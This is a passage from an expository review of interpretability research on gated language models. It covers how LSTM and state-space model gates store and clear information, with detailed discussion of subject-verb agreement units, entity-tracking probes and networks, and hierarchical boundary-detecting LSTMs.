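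Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, changed these gates directly. They gave Mamba models a name followed by a long phonebook and asked for that person's number. Accuracy was much higher when an extra word marked the correct entry. They then ran the unmarked version but copied in the gate values from the marked one for the roughly ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up the number. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked version, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unmarked level. Researchers could use the same method to study sentence ends, by replacing the gate values at full stops with values from the middle of a sentence and testing whether the previous sentence then has more influence on later predictions.

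*Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a transformer that has forget gates but no memory cell. Like other transformers, the model uses earlier tokens directly and gives each one a weight. It multiplies that weight by every forget gate value since the token appeared, just as an LSTM multiplies old content by every forget gate value since that content was stored. The paper plots the gates' combined effect for two attention heads, the parts of the model that assign these weights. One head forgot quickly and used mainly nearby tokens, while the other used the whole context.

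Liu (2026), in *First Passage Attention*, points out that a forget gate of this type cannot remove a recent token without weakening everything older. Likewise, a single LSTM cell cannot clear the current sentence and keep the topic of the paragraph, so the network has to store them in different cells. Liu's alternative can drop newer tokens while keeping older ones. A language model that uses it matched the Forgetting Transformer in perplexity and, unlike that model, found every passkey hidden in texts eight times its training length.

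## Subject-verb agreement and the gates of number units

There is little direct evidence about forget gates at the ends of sentences, but researchers have recorded gates in detail within sentences for one task, subject-verb agreement. A verb must agree with its subject in number (singular or plural), even when it comes many words later, so a network that predicts the next word has to remember the subject's number until then. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, traced this memory to two units of a plain LSTM and recorded their gates at each word. They used the same two-layer model from Gulordava and colleagues in which Chien and colleagues measured time scales.

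### The agreement task

In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb agrees with "boy", although "cars" is closer. Linguists call a noun like "cars" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. The network is given the sentence as far as "cars", and the experimenters compare the probabilities it assigns to "greets" and "greet". It passes if it assigns the correct form a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

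Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used this task to test whether LSTMs learn sentence structure. They first trained a small LSTM directly to predict whether the upcoming verb in a Wikipedia sentence was singular or plural, and it was wrong only 0.83% of the time. But a network given only the common nouns was wrong only 4.2% of the time, because most verbs have no attractor before them. Only sentences with attractors are therefore a serious test. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the noun-only network was wrong 46.4% of the time and the full one about 6%.

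A language model that learned from the text alone did worse than chance on the harder sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word is not enough to teach agreement. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues found the opposite with a language model that was fairly robust to attractors. They also tested it on nonsense sentences, made by replacing the original words with random ones of the same grammatical type, so that meaning gave no clue to the verb's number. In English, accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 74.1%. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) extends this idea to current models by replacing the subject with the invented noun "wug" or "wugs" and putting up to three attractors before the verb.

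Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues also reported near-human accuracy for LSTMs in 2018. But in other work that year they suggested, as did Tal Linzen and Brian Leonard, that surface rules could explain part of this accuracy. One such rule is to make the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence. This rule gives the right answer for "the boy near the cars greets" without any notion of a subject, and an accuracy score cannot distinguish it from real grammatical knowledge. Lakretz and colleagues gave this as their reason for looking inside the network.

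### Two units that carry number

Lakretz and colleagues used templates to generate 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where the ablation lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points.

| Sentence | Full network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
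|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | 54.0 | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | – | 63.7 |

Unit 988 matters for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones. They were the only units whose removal consistently brought accuracy close to chance on the sentences with attractors. Both are in the second layer, which feeds the prediction directly. On the natural sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 had little effect.

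Neither unit was essential when the verb came straight after the subject or after one or two adverbs. To find out what else encoded number, Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subject's number from the activity of all the other units when the subject appeared, then applied it at later words. By the second noun the classifier was consistently wrong, because the activity it relied on reflected that noun's number instead.

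Ten individual units in the second layer follow the number of the last noun. This is enough to choose the verb in "the boy greets", but in "the boy near the cars greets" it favors the plural "greet". Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random groups of ten did. These ten units may also cause many of the network's mistakes. Lakretz and colleagues noticed, but did not quantify, that the two number units nearly always held the correct number even when the network preferred the wrong verb.

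Without the relevant number unit, the network still gets about half of the sentences with an attractor right. It would get all of them wrong if it just agreed with the last noun, so some information about the subject must remain elsewhere in the network.

### The gates word by word

A unit that stores the subject's number has to clear its cell and write the new number at the subject, hold that number while it reads any other nouns, and output it just before the verb. These made-up values show how the singular unit could do this, starting from a leftover cell value of 0.30.

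| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.89 |
| near | 0.98 | 0.30 | −0.90 | −1.14 |
| the | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −1.11 |
| cars | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −1.07 |

At "boy", the low forget gate erases the old content and the open input gate writes a negative value, which stands for a singular subject. At "cars", the candidate is strongly positive, but the closed input gate lets almost none of it in. If both gates had responded to "cars" as they do to a subject, the cell would have risen to 0.80.

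The network predicts the verb while it reads "cars", so the output gate has to be open at that word. With an output gate of 0.95, the hidden activation is about −0.75. The singular unit's weights to singular verb forms are negative, so multiplying them by this negative activation raises the score of "greets". Its weights to plural forms are positive, so the same activation lowers the score of "greet".

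The gates that Lakretz and colleagues recorded largely follow this pattern in both units. The singular unit's input gate opens for singular subjects, and the plural unit's opens for plural ones. The plural unit's input gate stays closed on "cars" in "the boy near the cars", so it does not respond to every plural noun. The recordings are averaged over all the sentences of each type, which makes them much stronger evidence than the few chosen sentences in the translation experiments.

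The recordings depart from the ideal pattern on the word just after the subject, where the input gate is lower but not yet closed, as the table shows. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the boy scouts", the verb must agree with the second noun, so a gate that closed immediately after "boy" would leave the wrong number stored. Closing the gate one word late is fairly safe, because an unrelated noun rarely comes directly after the subject.

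The half-open gate may also strengthen the stored value. The input gate and the candidate are both less than 1 in absolute value, so a single write to an empty cell cannot take it below −1. But Lakretz and colleagues report that the singular unit's cell is below −1 just before the verb. Either the cell was not completely empty at the subject, or the unit added more negative content afterwards, most likely at the word after the subject.

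### A unit that follows sentence structure

To hold the subject's number until the verb, the gates need some signal that the verb has not yet arrived. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this signal in units that track sentence structure. They measured structure by syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers", then falls to 2 at "are", when the subject is complete.

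They trained a regression model to predict depth from the network's hidden activations, not from its gates. Depth tends to increase with position in the sentence, so they chose 4,033 words for which the two were unrelated. The model accounted for 85% of the variation in depth in sentences it had not seen ($R^2 = 0.85$).

A small number of units had unusually large weights in the regression, and Lakretz and colleagues call them syntax units. Removing them all together lowered accuracy on sentences with attractors more than removing random groups of the same size did. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five comparisons and just missed significance in the fifth ($p = 0.052$).

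One syntax unit, number 1150, has an especially clear pattern. Its cell value rises from the subject to the verb and then drops sharply. This happens even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, so the drop does not simply occur after the next verb.

Unit 1150 also has strong connections to the gates of both number units. Its hidden activation from the previous word enters their gate equations like this:

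$$f_t = \sigma(u_f\,h^{1150}_{t-1} + \dots), \qquad i_t = \sigma(u_i\,h^{1150}_{t-1} + \dots)$$

Lakretz and colleagues multiplied each weight by the sending unit's largest activation, then compared the weights $u_f$ and $u_i$ with those from other units. The table gives each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average connection.

| Connection from unit 1150 | To plural unit 776 | To singular unit 988 |
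|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

Suppose $u_f$ is 5, $u_i$ is −5 and all other inputs cancel out. While unit 1150 is at 0.8, the forget gate is at 0.98 and the input gate at 0.02, so the number unit keeps its content. When unit 1150 falls to −0.5 after the verb, the forget gate drops to 0.08 and the input gate rises to 0.92, so the number unit can store the number of a new subject.

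This arrangement could also explain why the input gate is slow to close. Unit 1150's activity builds up over the words between subject and verb, so its effect on the gates would be weakest just after the subject.

### Whether unit 1150 controls the gates

Unit 1150's weights push the gates in the right directions, but their z-scores alone do not show whether this push outweighs the gates' other inputs. Each gate also receives input from the 649 other units in its layer and from the layer below. If each of those other units contributed one standard deviation in a random direction, their total would typically be about $\sqrt{649} \approx 25$ standard deviations, which is more than the 7 to 16 from unit 1150. Most units are probably far below their largest activation at any given word, so the real total should be much smaller, and unit 1150 may well dominate.

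The ablations give some reason to doubt that unit 1150 alone keeps the number units' gates in the right positions. If it did, we would expect removing it to do about as much damage as removing a number unit. But when Lakretz and colleagues ablated every unit separately, only the two number units consistently brought accuracy down to near chance. Other inputs can probably hold the gates well enough without unit 1150. The group ablation shows that the syntax units matter together, but it does not isolate unit 1150 or show what happened to the gates.

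Lakretz and colleagues also did not fix any gate at a chosen value. Holding the plural unit's input gate open on "cars", with everything else unchanged, would show whether closing the gate protects the singular verb. Setting unit 1150 to zero and recording the gates would show whether that unit controls them. The evidence so far is that the gates follow the expected pattern, removing the cells affects performance, and the weights could connect the gates to the cells.

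Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, came closer to testing the gates in the same network. They took the difference $q$ between the scores of the correct and incorrect verbs and calculated how much it depends on the subject's number. With the chain rule from calculus, they split this influence into separate routes through the network:

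$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = \sum_{\text{paths}}\;\prod_{(n_1 \to n_2)} \frac{\partial n_2}{\partial n_1}$$

Here $x$ is the input for the subject, and each path is a chain of gates, candidates, cells and hidden activations from $x$ to the verb. The most influential path enters a second-layer cell through the candidate at the subject and stays in that cell until the verb. The path's influence is multiplied by the cell's forget gate at each word in between, so it can be strong only if that gate stays high.

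A different method confirms the importance of the two number units, which had the most influence of the 650 cells in the second layer. But Lu and colleagues disagree with Lakretz and colleagues about the units' roles. By this measure, both units matter for both singular and plural subjects, and also when the verb comes straight after the subject. Lu and colleagues suggest that the ablations exaggerated how specialised the units are, since an activation of zero may not be neutral for them.

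They then fixed most of the network at its average values over all the test sentences, letting only the candidates at the subject vary. Accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", averaged over all four combinations of singular and plural nouns, fell from 87% to 70%. With an adverb before the verb, it fell from 96% to 69%.

This test comes closest to fixing the gates, but it also fixed the candidates at all the other words, so the loss may not be due to the gates. Every sentence also had the same word order. If the averages were computed separately for each position, a fixed forget gate would still be high between subject and verb. The remaining 70% could therefore come from gates that follow that one sentence pattern and do not respond to the particular words.

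When they fixed only the candidates at the attractor or other intervening noun, accuracy rose to 93% without the adverb and 99% with it. That noun evidently influences the verb in the ordinary network. Like the subject, it acts through a candidate on the second-layer cells, but its influence is weaker. The gates therefore protect only partially against it, at least over the layer as a whole.

### Number in the rest of the gates

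Information about number is also present outside the gates of these two units. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained separate probes on the same network to predict the verb's number from each component of a layer. In sentences where the network preferred the correct verb, probes on the second layer's forget, input and output gates were right 86% to 87% of the time. Probes on that layer's cell values and hidden activations did slightly better, at 91% and 90%. In the first layer, all the scores were between 68% and 76%.

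In sentences where the network preferred the wrong verb, the probes on the second layer scored only 60% to 65%. This is hard to reconcile with the observation that the two number units nearly always hold the correct number, because a probe on the cell values could have relied on them. The number units may be less reliable in the natural Wikipedia sentences that Giulianelli and colleagues used than in short template sentences. The probes may also have learned to rely on other units that were easier to read on average.

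Giulianelli and colleagues found that the problem often began at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. They adjusted the cell values and hidden activations just after the subject so that the probes read the right number, and the network's accuracy rose considerably. This is good evidence that the stored number affects the choice of verb. But the adjustment bypassed the gates, so it does not show what they contribute.

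The gates' biases also affect which verb form the network chooses. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, divided the network's score for each verb into contributions from particular words and from the biases. When they counted only the biases' contributions, the network almost always chose a singular verb, so it was right for 98.8% of sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" and for none like "the boys near the car greet". Without those contributions, it was right for all of the sentences with plural subjects but only 60.5% of those with singular subjects.

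Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network defaults to singular verbs and needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural one. The default does not come from frequency, since the plural verb forms in these tests were over five times as common in the training text as the singular forms. The default may explain why removing the plural unit lowers accuracy on "the boys near the cars greet", while removing the singular unit has no such effect on "the boy near the car greets". When a plural attractor follows a singular subject, the network apparently needs the singular unit as well as the default.

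### Other seeds and languages

A result from one network could be an accident of its random starting weights. Lakretz and colleagues say they replicated their key findings in English networks with other starting weights and settings, but give no details. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) report a fuller replication in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They used the Italian network from Gulordava and colleagues and trained 19 more on the same text with different starting weights.

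In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit showed the same gate pattern as in English. Its input gate rose at the subject and then closed until the verb, and its forget gate stayed high in between. In seven of these networks, the unit stored both singular and plural, using cell values of opposite sign. In the other twelve, it responded to only one number, like the English units. Training therefore commonly produces this gate pattern, but how the cell represents number varies.

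The Italian sentences also avoid a weakness of the English ones. In the English template, the subjects were people and the nouns in the middle were mostly objects that gave a location, such as "car", so a gate could have told them apart by meaning. In the Italian sentences, both nouns referred to people, as in "il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce" ("the boy next to the woman knows"), and the gates still opened for the first and stayed closed for the second.

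Ablation had a smaller effect than in English. Removing a single unit never brought an Italian network down to chance. In the original Italian network, removing the most important unit lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects before a singular noun, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects before a plural noun. Across all 20 networks, removing two units lowered average accuracy for plural subjects to chance, and removing more lowered it to about 10%. The networks then chose the singular almost every time, the same default that Jumelet and colleagues found in English.

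A similar mechanism developed for gender. An Italian adjective agrees with its noun in gender, so the Italian for "the boy next to the woman is short" needs the masculine "basso". When the two nouns differed in gender, removing three of the 1,300 units brought average accuracy close to chance.

Lakretz and colleagues speculate that gates make networks more likely to keep features such as grammatical number in one or a few units, because each gate acts on only one cell. This fits the earlier finding that the best single unit in an LSTM marked word ends better than the best unit in a network without gates. Lakretz and colleagues did not test the idea on agreement. To do so, they would need to repeat their experiments on networks without gates.

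They also did not look for syntax units in Italian, because they lacked the resources. The evidence for the gate pattern therefore comes from 20 networks, while the detailed published evidence for unit 1150's role comes from only one.

Only the accuracy results extend to more languages. For *Do LSTMs See Gender?*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022) trained five LSTMs of the same design on French, each with different starting weights. The networks got subject-verb agreement right 95% of the time, and their gender agreement remained accurate over long distances. But when a noun between the subject and the adjective had the opposite gender and the same number, the adjective was right 91% of the time for singular subjects and 86% for plural ones. French articles show gender only in the singular ("le" and "la", but "les" for both), so the networks may have relied partly on the article. Sukumaran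 and colleagues suggest testing this with ablations, but did not run any.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies interventions to current models to study agreement and related constructions across fifteen languages. Not every language has every construction; Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number.

### Sentences with two dependencies

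All the English templates begin with the subject, so a unit that stored the first noun's number until the verb would pass all these tests. The Italian follow-up included sentences with two subjects and two verbs, which make this rule a less plausible explanation.

In sentences such as "the son says that the friend next to the boys knows", the two dependencies come one after the other. The main number unit held the number of "son" until "says", returned to near zero, then stored the number of "friend" and held it across "boys". The unit can therefore track nouns after the first, and it clears at the end of a grammatical dependency.

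In "the son that the boys observe avoids", the dependency between "boys" and "observe" sits inside the one between "son" and "avoids". The unit held the number of "son" through "observe", even though that verb is plural, and released it only at "avoids". A rule that held the first noun's number until the next verb would fail here. A more elaborate rule could still work, for example by skipping one verb whenever "that" comes directly after a noun. But such a rule already captures some sentence structure, so the disagreement is then about how general the network's grammar is.

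The same mechanism predicts errors on the inner verb, "loves", in "the sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid the farmer". While the number unit holds the plural of "sons", its input gate is closed, so it cannot also store the singular of "girl". The units that track the most recent noun have switched to "fathers", so the network has no reliable signal that the inner verb should be singular.

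Lakretz and colleagues tested the Italian network on 4,096 sentences of each type, and it failed as predicted. In these long nested sentences, when the two subjects differed in number, the network got the inner verb wrong more often than chance, usually because it used the outer subject's number. It did better than chance on the outer verb, although that verb is further from its subject. It also did better than chance on the inner verb when it came directly after its subject, where short-range units can help. When the two dependencies came one after the other, the network made almost no errors.

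To see whether people have the same difficulty, Lakretz and colleagues showed 61 Italian-speaking students similar sentences one word at a time and asked them to report violations. Like the network, people missed more wrong inner verbs than wrong outer ones when the two subjects differed in number. But they still did slightly better than chance on the long nested sentences ($p = 0.028$). Lengthening the inner dependency increased the effect of mismatched subjects in the network, but not significantly in people.

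The network's failure is strong evidence against a fully recursive grammar, which would treat the inner clause the same way as the outer one. More training text might not have helped, since the network had already been trained on 80 million words, more than a child hears in its first three years. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may have a similar limit one level higher, so that they can hold two long dependencies at once but not three, though the study did not test sentences with three.

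## Tracking people and things across a text

To choose the right verb, an LSTM has to keep one feature of the subject, its number, for a few words. Following a whole text requires more, because writers mention the same people and things repeatedly in different words. In this short passage, three entities appear twice each:

*Ana Ruiz met Tom in Buenos Aires. The city was hot, and he left early, but she stayed.*

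An LSTM could learn where each name begins and ends, so that it treats "Buenos Aires" as one unit. Some input gates might open at "Ana", stay open for "Ruiz" and close at "met". It could also learn which expressions refer to the same entity, such as "she" and "Ana Ruiz", "he" and "Tom", or "the city" and "Buenos Aires". To do this with its cells, the network would have to keep information about Ana Ruiz almost to the end of the passage while it took in Tom and the city.

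A network could recognise names without tracking entities through a text, and vice versa. English names usually start with capital letters, so a gate could find them by reacting to capitals, even if the cells lost each name a few words later. A network that only recognised names would miss mentions like "the city", which contain no name.

Nobody seems to have published recordings of a plain LSTM language model's gates at mentions of entities, so the evidence on both abilities is indirect, and there is very little on names. The boundary unit that left "Los Angeles" undivided was probably responding to how often the two words occur together. Names of people and places may also be hard to find in single units because they form an open class, as nouns do. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, reports that nouns involve many neurons, while small fixed classes such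 as articles and months of the year depend on few.

Recording gate values would not be difficult. *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM* reports an average input gate value of 0.444 for the word "not", and researchers could make the same calculation for names and pronouns in a language model.

### What hidden activations reveal about pronouns

There is more evidence about references to the same entity, though it comes from hidden activations. *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models* (Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda, 2020) compares an LSTM with a transformer trained on the same Wikipedia text. It tests both on OntoNotes, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the expressions that refer to the same entity. Neither language model was trained on these labels.

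For each pronoun, a probe had to find an earlier word that referred to the same entity, among the 60 words or punctuation marks before it. The probe took the last layer's hidden activations $h_i$ at each earlier position and $h_t$ at the pronoun, transformed them in the same way and multiplied the results:

$$u_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_i + b), \qquad \text{score}_i = u_i \cdot u_t$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The probe's answer was the position with the highest score. Sorodoc and colleagues trained $W$ and $b$ on 4,949 pronouns and tested the probe on 45,665 others.

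The probe was right for 64.8% of pronouns with the LSTM and 75.9% with the transformer. A rule that uses no network and just points to an earlier occurrence of the same pronoun was right for 61.3%, only 3.5 points below the LSTM.

The LSTM's activations contained grammatical information. The probe chose a singular noun for singular pronouns 97.7% of the time and a plural noun for plural pronouns 64.5% of the time. Some of its singular choices for plural pronouns were correct, since "they" can refer to a singular noun like "the audience". But number and gender only narrow down the candidates, so a better test of entity tracking is whether the probe can choose between candidates that share both.

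The table gives the probe's accuracy when the preceding text also contained a pronoun for a different entity. The last column is the accuracy of choosing one of the preceding pronouns at random.

| Competing pronouns | Share of test | LSTM | Transformer | Random pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 74.9 | 81.8 | 100 |
| At least one | 74.1% | 61.3 | 73.8 | 32.0 |
| One of the same number | 37.2% | 55.7 | 65.3 | 26.6 |
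| One of the same gender | 4.8% | 40.9 | 48.6 | 15.7 |
| The same pronoun | 10.3% | 39.7 | 49.1 | 20.3 |

Sorodoc and colleagues interpret the better-than-random results as a sign that the models partly distinguish entities. However, random choice is a weak baseline. Two nearby uses of "she" usually refer to the same woman, so always choosing the nearest matching pronoun would probably beat random choice too.

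Their second experiment deals with this problem. They trained another probe to judge whether two pronouns anywhere in a document referred to the same entity, then compared pairs with the same word and the same distance between them. Two uses of "she" for one woman had more similar activations than two uses for different women. The difference was much smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. Distant mentions of the same entity were also less similar on average than nearby mentions of different entities, so distance mattered more than identity.

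A model could produce this result without storing a record of each person. Sorodoc and colleagues point out that the contexts in which a text mentions one entity tend to be coherent and different from those of other entities. If one woman appears in sentences about a trial and another in sentences about a hospital, a cell that only kept the topic of the surrounding text for 30 words could make the activations at "she" differ.

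### Gender carried from a noun to a pronoun

Jumelet and colleagues came closer to examining the gates by using their method for verbs, which follows each word's contribution through the LSTM's gates and cells. They gave the network from Gulordava and colleagues sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because" and compared its scores for "he" and "she". Both continuations are grammatical, so accuracy would be meaningless, and the test is whether the score for "she" comes from "the woman".

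With only the contribution of a male noun phrase kept, the network preferred "he" in 86% to 98% of sentences, depending on the sentence type. With only that of a female noun phrase kept, it preferred "he" in about 1%. These figures exclude the output layer's bias, which favours "he". The biases inside the LSTM also favour "he", so the network has a default here, as it does for singular verbs. The full network preferred "he" in 84.6% of sentences even when both people had jobs stereotypically associated with women, such as "nurse".

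So the LSTM carries gender from a noun to a later pronoun, much as its number units carry the subject's number to the verb. But many people share a gender. If Ana Ruiz had met Eva instead of Tom, "she" could refer to either woman, and a cell that stored "female" would not distinguish them. Jumelet and colleagues also do not report the gates' values at the nouns, so we don't know whether input gates open there or whether forget gates preserve the stored gender afterwards.

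### Networks with a slot for each entity

In an LSTM, nothing assigns particular cells to particular people. Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, instead divided the memory into slots that could each hold one entity. Every slot $j$ has a key $w_j$, which stays fixed while the network reads and can identify the entity, and a content vector $m_j$, which can change. The network usually reads a sentence at a time, as a vector $s$, and computes one gate per slot:

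$$g_j = \sigma(s \cdot m_j + s \cdot w_j)$$

The gate opens if the sentence matches the slot's key, its content or both. The network then computes a candidate $\tilde{m}_j$ from the content, key and sentence, adds $g_j\tilde{m}_j$ to the content and rescales the result to length 1.

Henaff and colleagues illustrate the intended behaviour with the sentences "Mary picked up the ball" and "Mary went to the garden." The first sentence should open the gates for Mary and the ball, because it matches both keys, and the ball's slot should record that Mary has it. The second sentence doesn't mention the ball, but it matches the content of the ball's slot, which now includes Mary. If the key match is −3 and the content match is 5, the ball's gate is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, and the slot can record the ball's new location. A slot for John with matches of −3 and −1 would have a gate of $\sigma(-4) = 0.02$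 and barely change.

This describes how the gates ought to work, but Henaff and colleagues do not publish recordings of them. They did examine what the slots held after one story, in a version of the model with keys set to particular words. The slots for all four people and both objects held the correct locations. The slots for places held no useful information, most likely because no training question asked who or what was in a place.

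The questions and answers were the network's supervision. Nobody labelled which words referred to the same entity, but every wrong answer produced an error that training could use to adjust the gates. Training on these questions encourages tracking people much more directly than training to predict the next word, because most words depend little on who is where.

On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short artificial stories, the network trained on 10,000 examples per task had an average error of 0.5% and no task with an error above 5%. These figures are for the best of ten training runs on each task. With 1,000 examples per task, the average error rose to 29.6% and the network failed 15 tasks. Even an architecture built for entities apparently needs many examples to learn how to use its slots.

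Henaff and colleagues also compared the slot network with a plain LSTM. Two agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid, and the networks had to give both locations at the end. The LSTM made no errors on stories of 10 steps but was wrong 15.7% of the time at 20 steps and 22.6% at 40. The slot network had fewer parameters but made no errors at any of these lengths. An LSTM can therefore learn to track two changing entities over a short story, but in this test it was less accurate on longer ones.

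A test on children's books is closer to language modelling, because the correct answer is a word missing from the text. A network reads 20 sentences and chooses which of ten candidates fills a gap in the next sentence. For missing names, an LSTM was right 41.8% of the time and a simplified slot network 61.6%. For common nouns, the scores were much closer, at 56.0% and 58.8%. But the simplified network had one slot for each candidate, so the ten words it had to track were set in advance.

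### Do the slots track anything?

A network can score well even if its slots don't work as its designers intended. In *What do Entity-Centric Models Learn?*, Aina, Silberer and colleagues (2019) adapted the slot network to scripts from the television series *Friends*. They used labelled answers to train the networks to link words such as "I", "she" and "the woman" to the right characters. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text forwards and backwards, processed the words before they reached the slots.

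The slot network reached an average F1 of 52.5 over all the characters, compared with 34.4 for a bidirectional LSTM of similar size without slots. The two were about equal for the main characters, at 84.8 and 85.0, so the slot network's advantage was on characters with few examples.

Aina and colleagues then switched off the updates to the slots during testing, and the score did not fall, so the slots had not been tracking changes. Much of the advantage came from using the same vector for a character as a speaker and as someone mentioned, which lets the network learn once that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. First-person words made up 44% of the mentions. The slots also contained little information about the characters. On a test of whether they encoded gender, the network scored 61, where random guessing scored 50.

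Aina and colleagues offer two explanations. The LSTM already had a changing memory and may have done the tracking itself, or the *Friends* task, unlike the bAbI stories, may not have required updates. They did not test which is right, and recording the LSTM's gates would have been one way to start.

Finding an entity's mentions is also a large part of tracking it. *Tracking Discrete and Continuous Entity State for Process Understanding* (Gupta and Durrett, 2019) gave each entity in a description of a scientific process its own LSTM, and trained the system on labels for what happened to each entity in every sentence. The system scored an F1 of 58.6, compared with 40.2 for the Recurrent Entity Network. When each LSTM had to learn where its entity appeared instead of receiving the locations as input, the average score on sentence-level questions fell from 53.1 to 40.3.

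PeTra, a network for tracking people, learns from much sparser labels. As it reads, it can ignore a word, overwrite a memory cell with a new person, or link the word to a person already in a cell (Toshniwal, 2022, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*). In the passage about Ana Ruiz, it should write her to one cell and Tom to another, ignore "hot", and link "she" to the first cell. Ignoring a word resembles an LSTM cell with an open forget gate and a closed input gate, and overwriting resembles the reverse. Linking requires both gates to be open, so that the cell keeps the person and adds what is new. Toshniwal evaluated PeTra on GAP, a collection of passages in which annotators marked only one pronoun and two candidate names each. He also tested whether it could count the people in a passage.

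### Tracking at every word or waiting for the question

A network may not need to keep a running record of entities to answer questions about them. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied transformers given texts about seven boxes. Each text lists each box's contents, then describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a question such as what Box 1 contains.

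Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the last word before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with an accuracy near 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. Probes trained to predict which of the seven boxes, if any, held an object stayed below 0.3 for objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 0.12. They also could not decode a box's updated contents from the activations at the sentence that changed them. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information only when the input has identified the box being asked about.

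This strategy leads to particular mistakes because, when the text says that someone removed an object from a box, the transformer marks that object for suppression in general, not just for that box. A model that updated its record box by box would not need such a mark.

An LSTM cannot use the same strategy, because it has no access to earlier words when the question arrives. Any information it needs must already be in its cell values and hidden activations, so its gates have to select what to keep before the question appears. It could do this without keeping a separate, up-to-date record for each entity. For example, it could retain a rough list of the objects mentioned, with the recent ones represented most strongly, and produce a likely answer from that.

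The shuffling experiments by Khandelwal and colleagues make such a list plausible for long texts, because the LSTM's predictions depended on which words had occurred more than 50 words back but not on their order. Swapping the nouns in "the apple is in Box 1 and the peach is in Box 2" changes the facts but not which words occur, so an LSTM that had kept the facts should have made worse predictions after the shuffling. However, few words in ordinary text depend on such a fact from more than 50 words earlier, so the average over all words could barely change even if the LSTM had kept the facts. Repeating the test only on words that depend on such facts would show whether LSTMs keep them.

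## LSTMs built with boundary detectors

Researchers can search a plain LSTM's gates and cells for learned boundaries, or they can build in a component dedicated to marking boundaries and see where it learns to place them. Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016) took the second approach in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM (HM-LSTM) is a stack of LSTM layers, and each layer except the top one has a boundary detector that outputs 0 or 1 at every step. They trained the network to predict the next character, without boundary labels.

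### Update, copy and flush

At each character, every layer performs one of three operations:

- **Update** is an ordinary LSTM step.
- **Copy** leaves the cell values and hidden activations exactly as they were.
- **Flush** discards the old cell values and starts again from new content.

The choice depends on the output of the layer's own detector at the previous step and the output of the detector in the layer below at the current step.

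| Own detector, previous step | Detector below, current step | Operation | New cell value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Copy | $c_{t-1}$ |
| 0 | 1 | Update | $c_{t-1} \odot f_t + \tilde{c}_t \odot i_t$ |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | Flush | $\tilde{c}_t \odot i_t$ |

The bottom layer never copies, because it receives a new character at every step.

The next table shows a made-up example in which the string "the cat s" passes through two layers. The first detector fires at every space, and the second fires only after "the cat".

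| | t | h | e | space | c | a | t | space | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | update | update | update | update | flush | update | update | update | flush |
| Second detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | copy | copy | copy | update | copy | copy | copy | update | flush |

While layer 1 reads "the", layer 2 does nothing. At the space, the first detector fires and layer 2 takes in layer 1's hidden activations, which can summarise the word. Layer 1 then flushes on the "c". If layer 1 contained the word-length cell described earlier, which gains 0.2 per letter, the cell would now hold 0.2, whatever it held before. At the next space, layer 2 adds "cat" to its summary, and its own detector fires, sending the result up to a third layer.

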